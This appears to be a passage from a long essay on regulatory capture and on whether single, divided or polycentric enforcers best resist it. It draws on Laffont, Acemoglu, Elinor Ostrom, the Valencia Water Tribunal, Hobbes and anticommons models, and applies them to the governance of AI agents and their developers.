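An AI developer might face one body that tests how its agents behave and another that inspects its training records. Laffont and Martimort's result suggests keeping each body's findings from the other until both have reported. The drawback is that the two bodies might, by pooling their findings, understand an agent that neither could understand alone.

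### Several corrupt officials

Dividing authority among officials who are already corrupt may produce more bribery. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1993 that when several officials each control a firm and set their bribes separately, they demand too much in total, for much the same reason that several officials with access to one treasury take more than a single official would. Laffont replies that they leave out the government's response. A government that knows its regulators don't coordinate can exploit this by changing their rewards. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, concede that Shleifer and Vishny's result might be convincing where institutions are weak. This seems right, since a government that can't pay or dismiss its officials can't respond.

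Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, favors separating regulators when the regulated projects are large. Without separation, regulators who know the firm's type could coordinate to take its whole information rent.

Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, found that separating regulators is worth more in developing countries, where officials can collude more easily and public money is scarcer. But the same conditions make it more expensive, and therefore harder, to keep the regulators apart.

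Checks and balances carry a further risk, because officials who supervise each other can agree to overlook each other's faults without exchanging any money. Laffont and Meleu (1997), in *Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design*, studied two agents who monitor one another for the same principal. They found that the principal can be worse off when the two know more about each other, and that it may be better to drop one of the two supervisory roles or give it to a third party. This is a problem for Madison's scheme, in which the branches watch each other. It suggests arranging the checks in a chain or a circle so that no two officials inspect each other, although three officials in a circle could presumably also collude.

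### Separation over time

Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found a benefit of separation that does not depend on bribery. Regulators often need to commit to terms they will later regret. For example, a regulator may announce that any firm reporting high costs will get only a small contract, to discourage low-cost firms from overstating their costs. But once a firm has reported high costs, both the firm and the regulator would gain from enlarging the contract. Firms expect this, so the announcement fails to deter low-cost firms from lying.

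In Martimort's model, two regulators control the same firm, and one of them moves first. Compared with a single regulator, they get less efficient production out of the firm and leave it a smaller rent. If regulators could always keep their promises, the lost efficiency would simply be a disadvantage of separation. When they can't, it becomes an advantage, because having two regulators makes the original terms harder to renegotiate, which gives firms more reason to believe them. Two agencies would similarly make it harder for a developer to negotiate its way out of a safety condition after launch, even when the condition has turned out to be mistaken.

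Hiriart and colleagues divide the work by time instead. An inspector checks a firm's safety precautions before any accident, and an investigator examines the firm after one. Both assess whether the firm took enough care. They assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. If hiding a payment of b costs b²/24, for example, one payment of 12 costs 6 to hide, while two payments of 6 cost 3 in total. A single monitor who works both before and after accidents can be paid on more occasions, so the firm can keep each payment small. With separate monitors, the firm also risks the investigator uncovering its earlier deal with the inspector. This makes the inspector harder to bribe, and the government can afford to use both monitors more often.

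Hiriart and colleagues apply this argument to Canadian aviation. Canada's Department of Transport long set safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, and licensed airlines and crews. It also investigated crashes, including some it might have partly caused. The government eventually created the separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy, by contrast, merged the enforcement work of two offices that had separately handled safety policy and safety oversight at its nuclear sites. Hiriart and colleagues doubt that the merger was wise, but they base this on their model, not on accident records. Their argument would also apply to an agency that approved an AI agent for release and then had to investigate the damage the AI agent did.

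### When checks make an official cheaper

In all of these models, the government can pay officials for being honest. The theory that Forteza and Pereyra criticised shows what can happen when it takes away officials' illicit income and puts nothing in its place. It comes from Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*

In one model, a poor majority elects a president who cares about the income of the poor and about money for himself, though each additional sum he gets matters less to him than the last. With probability q, a rich minority is organised enough to offer him a bribe. Without checks, he alone sets taxes, payments to the poor and rents (the public money he keeps for himself). With checks, a legislator can take the rents instead, so the president has no reason to allow any.

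Suppose tax revenue is 100 and the president's satisfaction from money rises with its square root, scaled so that an unchecked president would keep 20 and give the poor 80. The rich can't profitably bribe him. At 20, he values one more unit for himself as much as one more unit for the poor, and he values each further unit for himself a little less. The rich would therefore have to pay him more than 1 to make him take 1 from the poor.

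Under checks, the president keeps nothing, and the poor get the full 100 if nobody bribes him. But a president with no rents values the first units of a bribe very highly. With these numbers, the most profitable bribe for the rich is again 20, and in return he makes the poor 40 worse off. The poor can therefore expect 100 − 40q under checks and 80 without them, so they should vote to remove the checks when q is above 0.5. The rich then lose their influence, which means that being better organised can hurt them.

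A public salary would help. If the treasury paid the president 5, the rich would be bribing a less needy president, and their best bribe would cost the poor only 20. The poor could then expect 95 − 20q under checks, and would keep the checks unless q was above 0.75. This is an argument for paying inspectors well, even when nobody can prove that a particular inspector has been honest.

Acemoglu and colleagues support their theory with recent Latin American history. Ecuador's voters elected Abdalá Bucaram in 1996 on a promise of redistribution, which he abandoned in office, and Lucio Gutiérrez later did much the same. Protests forced both out. Rafael Correa then campaigned against a political class that he said the rich controlled, and he told the congress in 2007 that his government was not for sale. Using a 2008 survey of 18 countries, Acemoglu and colleagues also found that poorer people,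 and people who wanted more redistribution, were more likely to support a president closing the congress if they lived in a country where the elite seemed to have captured politics than if they lived in a stronger democracy.

This evidence shows that many voters feared a bought government, but not that checks made the government cheaper to buy. The paper acknowledges that the presidents never made that argument in their speeches. One of its measures also counts a country as captured because it had already strengthened its president, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

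### Scattered agencies

Miller, Shughart and Tollison (1984), who all worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, make a different case against dividing regulatory authority in *A note on centralized regulatory review*. They start from Stigler's point that a small industry tends to beat the larger public, and argue that the public's disadvantage grows when many independent agencies issue rules one at a time.

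As a hypothetical example, suppose that each of 50 agencies is considering a rule that would give some industry 2 and cost consumers 3. If organising a campaign at any one agency costs consumers 5, they will not fight any of the rules and will lose 150. If all 50 rules have to pass through one reviewing office, consumers can organise once, perhaps at a cost of 20, with 150 at stake. Each industry has to persuade an additional office but has no more to gain. Miller and colleagues also see no reason to expect any particular industry to capture the reviewing office, because the reviewers deal with so many industries.

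Their main example is Executive Order 12291, which gave a presidential task force and the Office of Management and Budget authority to approve or reject executive agencies' rules. They also cite the economist Thomas Willett's argument that hardly any consumers would bother to oppose a tariff on nails, but more would take an interest in negotiations over the average level of all tariffs, where raising one means lowering another.

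The note predicts more speeches, articles and campaign contributions from the broad public under central review, but it offers no data on whether this happened. *The regulation of interdependent markets*, by Fiocco and Scarpa, also gives a reason to expect industry to lobby more when there is only one regulator. It models two monopolies that sell substitutes, such as gas and electricity. A single regulator who favours one firm will cut back the other, so each firm lobbies harder to avoid losing out. Separate regulators remove this rivalry but coordinate the two markets less well. In the model, separation is better on balance when the products are close enough substitutes.

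The bigger limitation is that central review works mainly against favours that require official action, such as a tariff or a barrier against new rivals, because these need the reviewers' approval. An industry that wants to escape regulation needs no such approval, and review gives it a second office where it can get a rule stopped. Central review may therefore defend well against the capture that Stigler described but poorly against the inaction that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

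### How many officials the briber needs

These results differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how many officials someone has to buy to get what he wants. In Laffont and Martimort's model, a firm that wants to keep its whole rent must silence every regulator who has found evidence. In the basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the president alone sets taxes and payments, and the legislator can only move rents around, so the rich need to bribe only the president. Miller and colleagues have in mind agencies that each control a separate subject, so an industry needs to buy only the one that makes its rules, however many agencies the government has.

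Acemoglu and colleagues test this in an extension of their model. They add a judge who always discovers bribes but whom the rich can also bribe, so the rich must pay two people. In the example with tax revenue of 100 and no salaries, the rich would pay the president and the judge 5 each, and the poor would lose 20 instead of 40. The poor would then never be worse off with checks than without them, even if the rich were always organised. The improvement disappears if the judge belongs to the rich group, because he prefers the corrupt outcome and would stay silent without a bribe.

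For AI agents, this favours giving several bodies access to the same developer and letting each publish evidence or open a case without the others' permission. If one body instead oversaw medical agents, another financial agents and a third military agents, authority would also be divided, but a developer of medical agents would still have only one body to buy.

The price of bribing a regulator matters only if he has found something he could be bribed to hide. Laffont describes a 1999 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole in which the government can reward officials only according to the decision that follows from their work. An official who looks for evidence on both sides of a question has a reason to stop once he finds some on one side, because evidence for the other side would cancel it and he would lose his reward. If two officials each argue one side, both will keep looking. A government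 could apply this to AI agents by rewarding one team for finding dangerous behaviour and another for finding evidence of safety. That would help against laziness as well as bribery, but it would do little for an enforcer that has been outgrown by those it oversees, since neither team can earn a reward for evidence it can't recognise.

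## The polycentric view: many overlapping authorities

The economists' models assume a government that designs its regulators, pays them and can rearrange them. Writers on polycentric governance start with places that had no such designer, where towns, water boards and courts grew up separately and had to reach agreements with one another. They argue that such an arrangement can keep order. If they are right, capturing any one body is worth less, because people can bypass it.

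### Where the idea came from

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, traced the term "polycentric" to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who published *The Logic of Liberty* in 1951. Polanyi contrasted a directed order, in which a superior commands subordinates, with a polycentric order, in which many people act independently and adjust to one another under shared rules. Buyers and sellers do this, and so do judges, who decide their cases separately but read and criticise each other's reasoning. Polanyi did not extend the idea to government itself, which he seems to have left to some final authority.

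The political scientist Vincent Ostrom had already made that extension. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) is about American cities and their suburbs, where counties, towns, special districts, and state and federal agencies all govern the same people. Reformers called this a "crazy-quilt pattern" and wanted to merge the pieces into one large government, which Ostrom and his colleagues called "Gargantua".

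They replied that overlap need not be wasteful. The FBI and a town's police both investigate crimes, for example, but they do different work for different people. But Ostrom and his colleagues thought a patchwork works well only if each unit's size fits the problem it handles, the units cooperate where each would gain, and they have some way to settle their conflicts.

In 1972 Ostrom admitted that the earlier article had neglected the last of these. Independent towns need law between them, and that law seems to need an enforcer above them all. Drawing on Madison and Hamilton, he argued that a single enforcer cannot uphold a constitution that binds the government, because it would have to enforce the constitution against itself, but several bodies can enforce it against each other. He wrote that nobody had yet conceived of a government where "a constitution can be enforced by a specialized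 enforcer".

Ostrom counted the separation of powers as one kind of polycentric order, but polycentric governance more broadly works differently. Separated branches can punish someone only by acting together. In a metropolitan area, authorities enforce rules more in parallel. A city, a county and a state may each make rules, enforce them and judge breaches, so a resident whom one of them fails can try another.

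Polycentric governance also differs from simple decentralization. A ministry can close the regional offices it opens, whereas a polycentric body holds its authority in its own right. Often the people it governs founded it. For example, farmers who dig a canal might set up an association to run it, and associations with repeated disputes might agree on a court to settle them.

Ostrom also distrusted a single hierarchy because its leaders have more to decide than they can handle and subordinates slant their reports to please them. The leaders gradually lose control without noticing, as an enforcer can when the system it oversees outgrows its capacity.

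### Small and large police departments

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to Vincent, worked with colleagues at Indiana University to test the reformers' claim that merged police departments would be cheaper and better because they were larger. Her teams compared similar neighbourhoods, some served by their own small department and others by a big-city force. They began in Indianapolis and went on to Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Across several measures, they never found the big force performing better than its small neighbours.

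A broader study of 80 metropolitan areas found that police departments got more out of their staff and equipment where many separate departments did the work that residents see, such as patrol. But for radio communications and crime laboratories, areas with only a few providers did better. Someone designing oversight of AI agents might copy this by having many inspectorates share a few expensive testing laboratories.

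These studies are good evidence against the claim that fragmented policing must be inefficient. They are weaker evidence about capture, which they did not measure. They also provide little evidence about overlap, because they mostly compared small departments operating side by side, and two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. A suburb could buy services from a larger department and switch if it was dissatisfied, which a neighbourhood inside a big city could not do.

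The Ostroms' findings supported community policing, in which officers work closely with the residents of one area, and many American departments adopted it. However, *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that it has been generally ineffective and often hard to sustain, and attributes this to strategic interplay between federal, state and local agencies. If that is right, higher levels of government can make a local body less effective without abolishing it. A department that depends on federal goodwill presumably has less reason to care what its residents think.

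### What lasting commons had in common

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users would inevitably ruin such a resource. Many scholars concluded that these resources needed either a government or a private owner.

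Elinor Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies and found enough detail to compare 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of fishers. Over 70 per cent of the farmer-managed irrigation systems performed well, a larger share than of the government-managed ones. Three quarters of the fishing groups had their own rules about who could fish where. Ostrom then looked for specific rules that the successful cases shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place. So she looked for more general features, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight design principles.

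Four of these principles matter most for enforcement. Monitors are users themselves or answer to users. Sanctions are graduated, with small penalties for first offences and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. Users can settle disputes locally, quickly and cheaply. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance is nested, for example with a group for each ditch, an association for each canal and a council for the river. The other principles are clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in changing the rules, and a government that lets them organise.

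The principles rest on the idea that most people will keep a rule if they believe others are keeping it. Monitoring gives them reason to believe this. A small first fine shows the offender that somebody noticed, without driving out a neighbour who made a mistake or had a bad year.

Ostrom and two economists, Roy Gardner and James Walker, tested part of this in the laboratory. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one whose returns fell as the group put more into it. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared investment. In theory, selfish players would put in 64, and the players put in even more. When the experimenters let players pay to fine each other, overuse fell, but the fines, a few of them apparently imposed in revenge, cost the players more than they gained. Groups that could talk first and then chose their own system of fines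 did far better, earning 90 per cent of the maximum after paying for the fines. The power to punish was therefore much more effective when the players had agreed on how to use it.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined field evidence from 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. It drew 77 cases from the detailed studies and recorded whether each had succeeded in the long run and which principles it met. The table gives the counts for the principles closest to enforcement. The last column is the number of cases that fit the principle (those that met it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed) divided by the number that contradict it.

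| Principle | Successes among cases that met it | Successes among cases that lacked it | Fitting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Cheap local dispute resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 3.2 |
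| Nested levels | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

The principle that monitors should be accountable has the strongest support of any. Cox and colleagues illustrate it with two forests in Nepal from a study by Gautam and Shivakoti. In one, the households hired two guards, paid them from their own contributions and supervised them. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards and the villagers had no part in overseeing them, and by the end of the study people were taking too much wood.

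Nested levels have the weakest support, and the association could be due to chance (p = 0.065). This is a problem for the polycentric view, because nesting is the principle closest to its central claim. The commons literature has fairly convincing evidence that users should control their monitors, but much less convincing evidence that adding layers of authority helps.

The counts are also limited because many studies did not mention every principle, so each row rests on a different subset of cases. A scholar who visits a thriving fishery may also look harder for the reasons it thrives. Causation can also run in reverse. Agrawal and Chhatre found that, among 95 Indian forests, those in worse condition tended to have guards, apparently because villagers hired them after the forest had begun to decline. Cox and colleagues worked at Ostrom's university and thanked her for comments on the manuscript,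 though they tried to limit bias by following each study's conclusions instead of their own impressions.

### Who watches the water in Valencia

Eight irrigation canals take water from the river at Valencia, in eastern Spain. Each has its own association of irrigators, with its own ordinances, a guard and a head called a syndic. The eight syndics also sit together as the Tribunal de las Aguas, or Water Tribunal, at a door of the cathedral every Thursday at noon. The tribunal's *Operation* describes its procedure.

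A case starts when someone notices a breach, such as a farmer taking water on the wrong day or flooding his neighbour's field. The guard usually files the complaint, according to Tribunal de las Aguas' *Key features*, but a farmer can also accuse another directly. The guard then summons the accused to appear the following Thursday.

At the hearing, the guard presents the case or introduces the private accuser, and the accused replies. Both speak for themselves, in Valencian, without lawyers or papers. They can call witnesses or ask the judges to inspect the site. The syndics decide immediately, without the syndic of the canal involved. If the accused irrigates from the right bank of the river, the syndics from the left bank propose the sentence, and vice versa. The penalty comes from the ordinances of the offender's own canal, and that canal's syndic carries it out.

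The same court can try canal employees and the syndics themselves. Syndics also stand for election by their canal's members. In March 2026, for example, the Tribunal de las Aguas reported that members of the Rascanya canal had re-elected their syndic.

If a water thief bribes the guard, the neighbour whose field stays dry can still accuse him. Bribing his own syndic does not help at the trial, because that syndic has to stand aside. He would have to win over judges from canals that gain nothing from his theft, in front of everyone who came to watch. His best chance is probably after the verdict, which his own syndic enforces.

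Another weakness of the arrangement is that nobody can appeal against a verdict. The syndics also meet every week and could go easy on each other's friends, the danger Laffont and Meleu found when officials supervise one another. Rotating the case to the opposite bank makes a single favour less useful but would not stop an ongoing exchange of favours.

*Not only peasants* (2017), a study of the medieval and early modern records, rejects Elinor Ostrom's belief that Valencia's irrigation system had changed little in a thousand years. It also rejects the idea that the irrigators governed themselves. The irrigation associations included many people who were not peasants. All three deputies whom the Favara canal appointed in 1493 were knights and lords from villages on the canal, and from 1597 the canal's regulations needed the approval of the kingdom's governor. The court's present procedure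 is still a good design, but its age does not prove that ordinary farmers kept it free of powerful neighbours for centuries.

### What a briber would be buying

Most of this research concerned efficiency or overuse and dealt with bribery only incidentally, but it implies a defence against capture. When a town inspector ignores a polluter, residents can complain to the county or the state. When a canal's officers treat a farmer unfairly, he can take them before the syndics of the other canals. Voters can replace a bad official, and a town can end its contract with one police department and hire another. Each of these options lowers the price of an official's silence, as a second regulator did in the economists' models.

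Neighbouring authorities also make it easier to see when one has failed. Suppose that eight similar districts each have an inspector, and that honest inspectors find a breach on about 10 per cent of their visits. If one inspector finds only two breaches in 100 visits, his result needs explaining, because an honest inspector would have about a 1 in 500 chance of finding so few. If a single national inspectorate covered all eight districts and found breaches on 2 per cent of its visits, there would be no other rate to compare that with. The comparison also fails if one company has bribed all eight inspectors.

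These two defences interfere with each other, which the literature tends to overlook. Comparison works best when each body has its own territory, because it is then clear which one failed. Bypassing requires bodies to share a territory, which lets each blame the others for a breach that none of them stopped. The police studies support comparison and the Valencian court supports outside judges, but neither provides much evidence about several authorities enforcing rules against the same people at once.

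### When local capture is easier

If local bodies were much easier to capture than national ones, dividing authority among them would give industry easy targets. Madison's argument in *Federalist 10* implies that they are easier to capture, because a small community has fewer interests to resist a dominant one. *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), by the economists Bardhan and Mookherjee, examines when this is true.

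In their model, two parties compete for votes and a lobby of rich citizens gives them campaign money. Informed voters judge the parties partly by their policies, while campaign spending sways the uninformed. Each party ends up choosing policy as if a poor voter's welfare counted only as much as the share of poor voters who are informed. A rich voter's welfare counts as

a + s × c × g,

where a is the share of rich voters who are informed, s is the share of the rich who pay for the lobby, c is how well campaign money works and g is the party's chance of winning. Campaign money works better where more voters are uninformed.

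Suppose 90 per cent of the rich and 30 per cent of the poor are informed, half of the rich pay for the lobby, and c is 2. A party with an even chance of winning (g = 0.5) gives a rich voter a weight of 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 1.4, and a poor voter a weight of 0.3. If the party is nearly certain to win (g = 0.9), the rich voter's weight rises to 1.8. In a poorer district with more uninformed voters, c might be 2.8, and the rich voter's weight would be 1.6 even in a close race.

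Local government is more prone to capture than national government if voters follow national politics more closely than local politics, or if the rich find it harder to organise across a whole country. The same is true if each district is a safe seat for one party or the other while the national contest is close. But if the districts are all alike, local elections are less predictable than national ones, because local surprises average out in a national vote. Lobbies then have less reason to invest in the local favourite, so capture is lower locally.

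In the longer version of the paper, Bardhan and Mookherjee (1999) also conclude that decentralization tends to increase capture in districts with high inequality and reduce it in those with low inequality. A local inspector should therefore be at greater risk of capture in a mining town with a single employer than in a mixed farming district. The risk would also be greater in a state or small country whose economy depends on one AI company.

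Bardhan and Mookherjee don't think theory can settle which level of government is safer from capture overall. The little evidence they had did not support the usual fear that elites capture local government more easily. In a Bangladeshi schooling programme, Galasso and Ravallion found that failures to reach the intended families were less severe at the local level, and surveys of Indian voters gave no sign of greater local capture.

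A defender of polycentric governance can also reply that the model offers a choice between local and national government, whereas a polycentric system has both. If a mining company controls the town council, residents can ask the state to intervene. The reply is fair as long as the state can act without the council's agreement and does not depend on the same company.

### Power behind the many bodies

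*The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2019) makes a more basic objection, that scholars of polycentric systems map the formal bodies and pay too little attention to who gets their way. Some actors have power by design, meaning the legal authority to make rules or spend money. Officials on the ground have pragmatic power, because they decide how to interpret a rule and when to overlook a breach. Lobbyists, campaigners and the media have framing power, because they influence what people think the problem is.

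The European Union's Water Framework Directive shows how the three kinds interact. European institutions committed member states to cleaner, better-managed rivers and a new plan for each river basin every six years. Local officials close to farming interests then used their discretion to weaken the standards, and the farming industry portrayed the directive as interference by distant bureaucrats in Brussels. The Australian government, the state of Queensland and UNESCO's World Heritage system all have formal roles in protecting the Great Barrier Reef, but officials aligned with industry avoided applying some of the rules against new threats.

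In both places, an industry got much of what it wanted by capturing only the officials who applied the rules, without capturing even the most senior body. Morrison and colleagues add that a system with many institutions can hide such behaviour, which seems to contradict the claim that failure is visible beside its neighbours. Both claims can be true if visibility depends on whether people can trace a bad result to one body. Everyone on a canal knows whose guard was on duty when the water disappeared, but a reef's decline is harder to trace because it happens over decades, for many reasons and under several authorities.

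One reply is that these systems were not polycentric enough. Vincent Ostrom had said from the start that the arrangement works only if no single set of decision makers dominates all the others. The reply is consistent with his theory, but it risks making the theory impossible to refute, because defenders can always say that a captured system no longer counts as polycentric. Morrison and colleagues more helpfully point out that two systems can look equally dispersed on paper while one is far more concentrated in practice. A designer therefore has to examine who wins disputes.

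The other reply is that a single authority would be no better. Officials in a unified water ministry also have discretion, and farmers can lobby them. Morrison and colleagues do not compare the two, but they say that all governance involves unequal power. They also grant that other bodies can step in when one fails, and that having many centres of authority gives weaker groups more opportunities. Under REDD+, a United Nations scheme that pays developing countries to preserve forests, local elites and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" took benefits meant for others. But local organisations used the scheme to win indigenous groups more secure rights to their land.

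### From canals to AI agents

*When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists, applies Elinor Ostrom's ideas directly to AI. It proposes leaving most rules on the use of AI to bodies that know each field. A medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, a malpractice insurer could charge those practices more, and a hospital's purchasing officer could decline to buy the tools. AI companies would then have to satisfy many authorities instead of capturing one regulator. The board, insurer and purchasing officer have overlapping authority because each can separately influence the same hospital.

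The essay concedes that such bodies cannot break the concentration of the most powerful models in a few companies, and it leaves the security of those models and the limits on dangerous capabilities to states. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge a limit: they studied communities and could not say whether the principles hold for anything much larger.

Several conditions that made the commons cases work are hard to reproduce with AI agents. Villagers know who is entitled to fish, but a person can copy an AI agent, rename it or run it from another country. Graduated sanctions lose their force if nobody can tell that a second offence came from the same agent. Clear rules on membership were among the best-supported principles in the 2010 review, where only two of the 24 cases that lacked them succeeded.

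Conduct on a canal is also easy to see, especially for the person who loses water. An AI agent's actions may look like ordinary network traffic, and its victims may not learn of the harm for months. The company that runs the agent often owns the records that would reveal a breach, so monitors would have to rely on the company they are monitoring for evidence.

Farmers expect to share the canal with the same neighbours for decades, so a bad reputation does them lasting harm. Cox and colleagues note that cooperation still weakens when outside markets make villagers less dependent on the resource. An operator may retire an AI agent within weeks, so sanctions would have to fall on the developer or operator, which has money and a reputation to lose, although a small firm can close and reopen under another name.

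The people monitoring AI agents would also have different motives from irrigators, who both use the water and need it to last. Someone who uses an AI agent may benefit from it while strangers bear the harm, and would then have little reason to report it. One reader of the Cosmos essay raised the opposite problem, that taxi drivers might declare a technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. An expert body that can block AI agents on its own might therefore enforce too little or too much, depending on who gains from the agents.

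These conditions hold best inside an organisation such as a hospital or a bank, which can register the agents it runs, keep its own records of what they do and expect to deal with the same suppliers for years. They hold least well for an agent that anyone can download and run anonymously.

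## The case for one strong enforcer

Advocates of a single enforcer start from the problem that multiple enforcers can give contradictory orders. If a hospital's AI agents answer to a licensing board, an insurer and a state inspector, the hospital may get conflicting orders, and someone will have to decide which one to follow. The oldest argument for a single enforcer comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English Civil War.

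### Hobbes on divided power

Hobbes thought the main powers of government are of little use separately. A ruler who keeps the courts but gives up the army cannot enforce the judges' decisions, and one who keeps the army but gives up taxation cannot pay the soldiers. If different bodies hold these powers, each can disable the rest, so he wrote that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". He blamed the English Civil War on the widespread belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared sovereignty.

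He also explained how a stalemate might turn violent. Where an assembly controls taxes and a king commands the army, the government sometimes fails to agree on good laws, but more often it runs short of money. A ruler who can't raise money in time for a war first uses tricks to collect small sums, and eventually must take what he needs by force or lose the state.

A judge could settle such quarrels, but Hobbes argued that a judge with the power to punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a judge of his own, and so on without end. Vincent Ostrom's answer was to have several bodies enforce the rules against one another, which removes the need for an endless chain of judges. But somebody still has to make the final decision in each dispute. Even the Water Tribunal in Valencia issues verdicts that nobody can appeal.

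Hobbes also thought a king less prone to corruption than an assembly. He argued that a king is only as rich as his subjects and so has little to gain by ruining them, whereas a member of an assembly may profit more from treacherous advice than from public prosperity. He admitted that a king might take everything a subject owned to enrich a flatterer, but thought that assemblies had more favourites to enrich. The argument about the king's wealth applies poorly to a modern regulator, whose salary does not rise when the country prospers.

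Many countries have divided these powers for generations without a civil war, so Hobbes's prediction was too strong. His argument also covered only the powers a sovereign needs to protect his subjects. He let a sovereign hand over lesser powers, such as coining money. By this logic, a government could safely set up ten AI inspectorates if it could overrule them all. The argument applies more directly between countries, because none of them can overrule the others.

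### Who takes the blame

In 2011, more than a dozen US federal agencies shared responsibility for food safety, according to a government count cited in Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*. When food makes people ill, each agency can plausibly say that another should have caught the problem.

Shared blame can also make agencies less careful. Suppose a thorough inspection costs an agency 3 and prevents a disaster that otherwise has a 50% chance of happening, and the agency responsible for a disaster loses 10 in budget and reputation. A sole agency will inspect, because it would otherwise expect to lose 5. If two agencies could each inspect and would share the blame equally, each expects to lose only 2.5 by doing nothing, so neither inspects.

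Doran, a legal scholar, adds that Congress rarely chooses overlap for its own sake. Its committees create programmes to protect and extend their own jurisdiction, and legislators can use the duplicates to do favours for constituents and interest groups. He also credits the committees with letting legislators specialise and learn more about a subject. But if he is right about the cause, overlap among agencies is not evidence that anybody thought it prudent.

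Martin Landau's 1969 article, the classic reply, opens with an emergency landing he had been through. The plane's rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought that public agencies needed similar backups, and that reformers who removed every duplicate were removing those backups.

His second argument bears more directly on blame. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors. Nobody can blame an agency for a failure that nobody has noticed, and people often notice a failure only when they see someone else do better. Acquisition Talk gives the example of the American defence department, which was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch and had no way of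 knowing that this was too much until SpaceX showed that a launch could cost under $100 million. So although a single enforcer is easy to blame for a visible disaster, it is hard to blame for years of mediocre work.

A reader of the blog objected that central planners can buy redundancy too. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary whom the blog's author blamed for eliminating duplication, also gave the country three separate ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Similarly, a single AI agency could pay two rival teams to test every agent. But the agency's head could close a team whose findings he disliked.

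### Too many vetoes

*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) models what happens when several people can each forbid the use of a valuable resource. The legal scholar Michael Heller had called this an anticommons, because it reverses the problem of the overused commons. Too many people have the right to exclude others, so the resource goes to waste.

Their example is a vacant lot beside a village, where people would like to park. The more cars use it, the less each space is worth, so that

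P = a − bQ,

where P is what a driver will pay, Q is the number of cars, and a and b are constants. One person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and a driver needs both. Each seller sets his own price to earn as much as he can. With n sellers, each charges a/(n + 1), and the number of cars is (a/b)/(n + 1). The value that the lot produces is n(a²/b)/(n + 1)², which approaches zero as n grows.

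The table works this out for a = 12 and b = 0.1.

| Permits a driver needs | Price of each | Total price | Cars | Value produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 60 | 360 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 | 320 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 110 |

With one seller, the lot holds 60 cars, the best number because any more would crowd it. With eleven sellers, it is nearly empty, even though each permit is cheap. A seller who raises his price also drives customers away from all the other sellers, but he counts only his own loss. Overuse is the opposite problem. If two people could each admit as many cars as they liked, they would let in 80 between them, and the lot would again produce 320.

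Buchanan and Yoon saw the same pattern in Sardinia, where an investor who wanted to build a resort with a hunting preserve needed permits from several regional agencies, including a tourist board and a wildlife agency. They acknowledged that the model only partly fits officials, who usually can't keep the fees and may be legally allowed to refuse a permit only for a good reason. But officials' lack of a financial motive may make things worse, since permit sellers who care about money could strike a bargain or merge, while a zealot who opposes the project on principle will not take compensation. They also granted that environmental agencies with a veto had stopped some harmful projects as well as useful ones.

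The model implies that if an action needs the consent of five agencies, it will happen too rarely. Too little enforcement suits companies that break the rules, while too few releases of AI agents hurt companies that keep the rules and the people who would have used their products.

Parallel enforcement has the same problem. If any one agency can order an AI agent off the market, the developer in effect needs every agency to tolerate it.

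### Expertise and speed

A laboratory that can test the most advanced AI agents costs about the same whether it serves one agency or fifty, so dividing a fixed budget among small agencies may leave none of them able to afford one. Small agencies may also struggle to hire staff. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, compares the $1.5 million that a researcher can earn in industry with a $150,000 government job. He thinks that a government can compete only by offering a mission, prestige and interesting problems. A single national agency seems more likely to offer these than one of fifty small ones.

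Small enforcers could instead share experts. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* notes that most state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, lack the technical staff to evaluate the AI products sold in their states. It proposes a federally funded network of experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission, to give state enforcers and courts neutral help. It also recommends that Congress again have its own technical advisers, as Congress did from 1972 until it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Sharing experts would answer much of the objection about cost, but the network would become a target for capture, since whoever controlled it would control the technical advice given to all fifty states.

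The case for a single enforcer seems clearest in emergencies. Hobbes observed that an army is strong because it has one commander, and that even assemblies appoint temporary dictators when in great danger. He added that these dictators have often kept the power. He meant this as a criticism of assemblies, but it also counts against giving anyone emergency powers.

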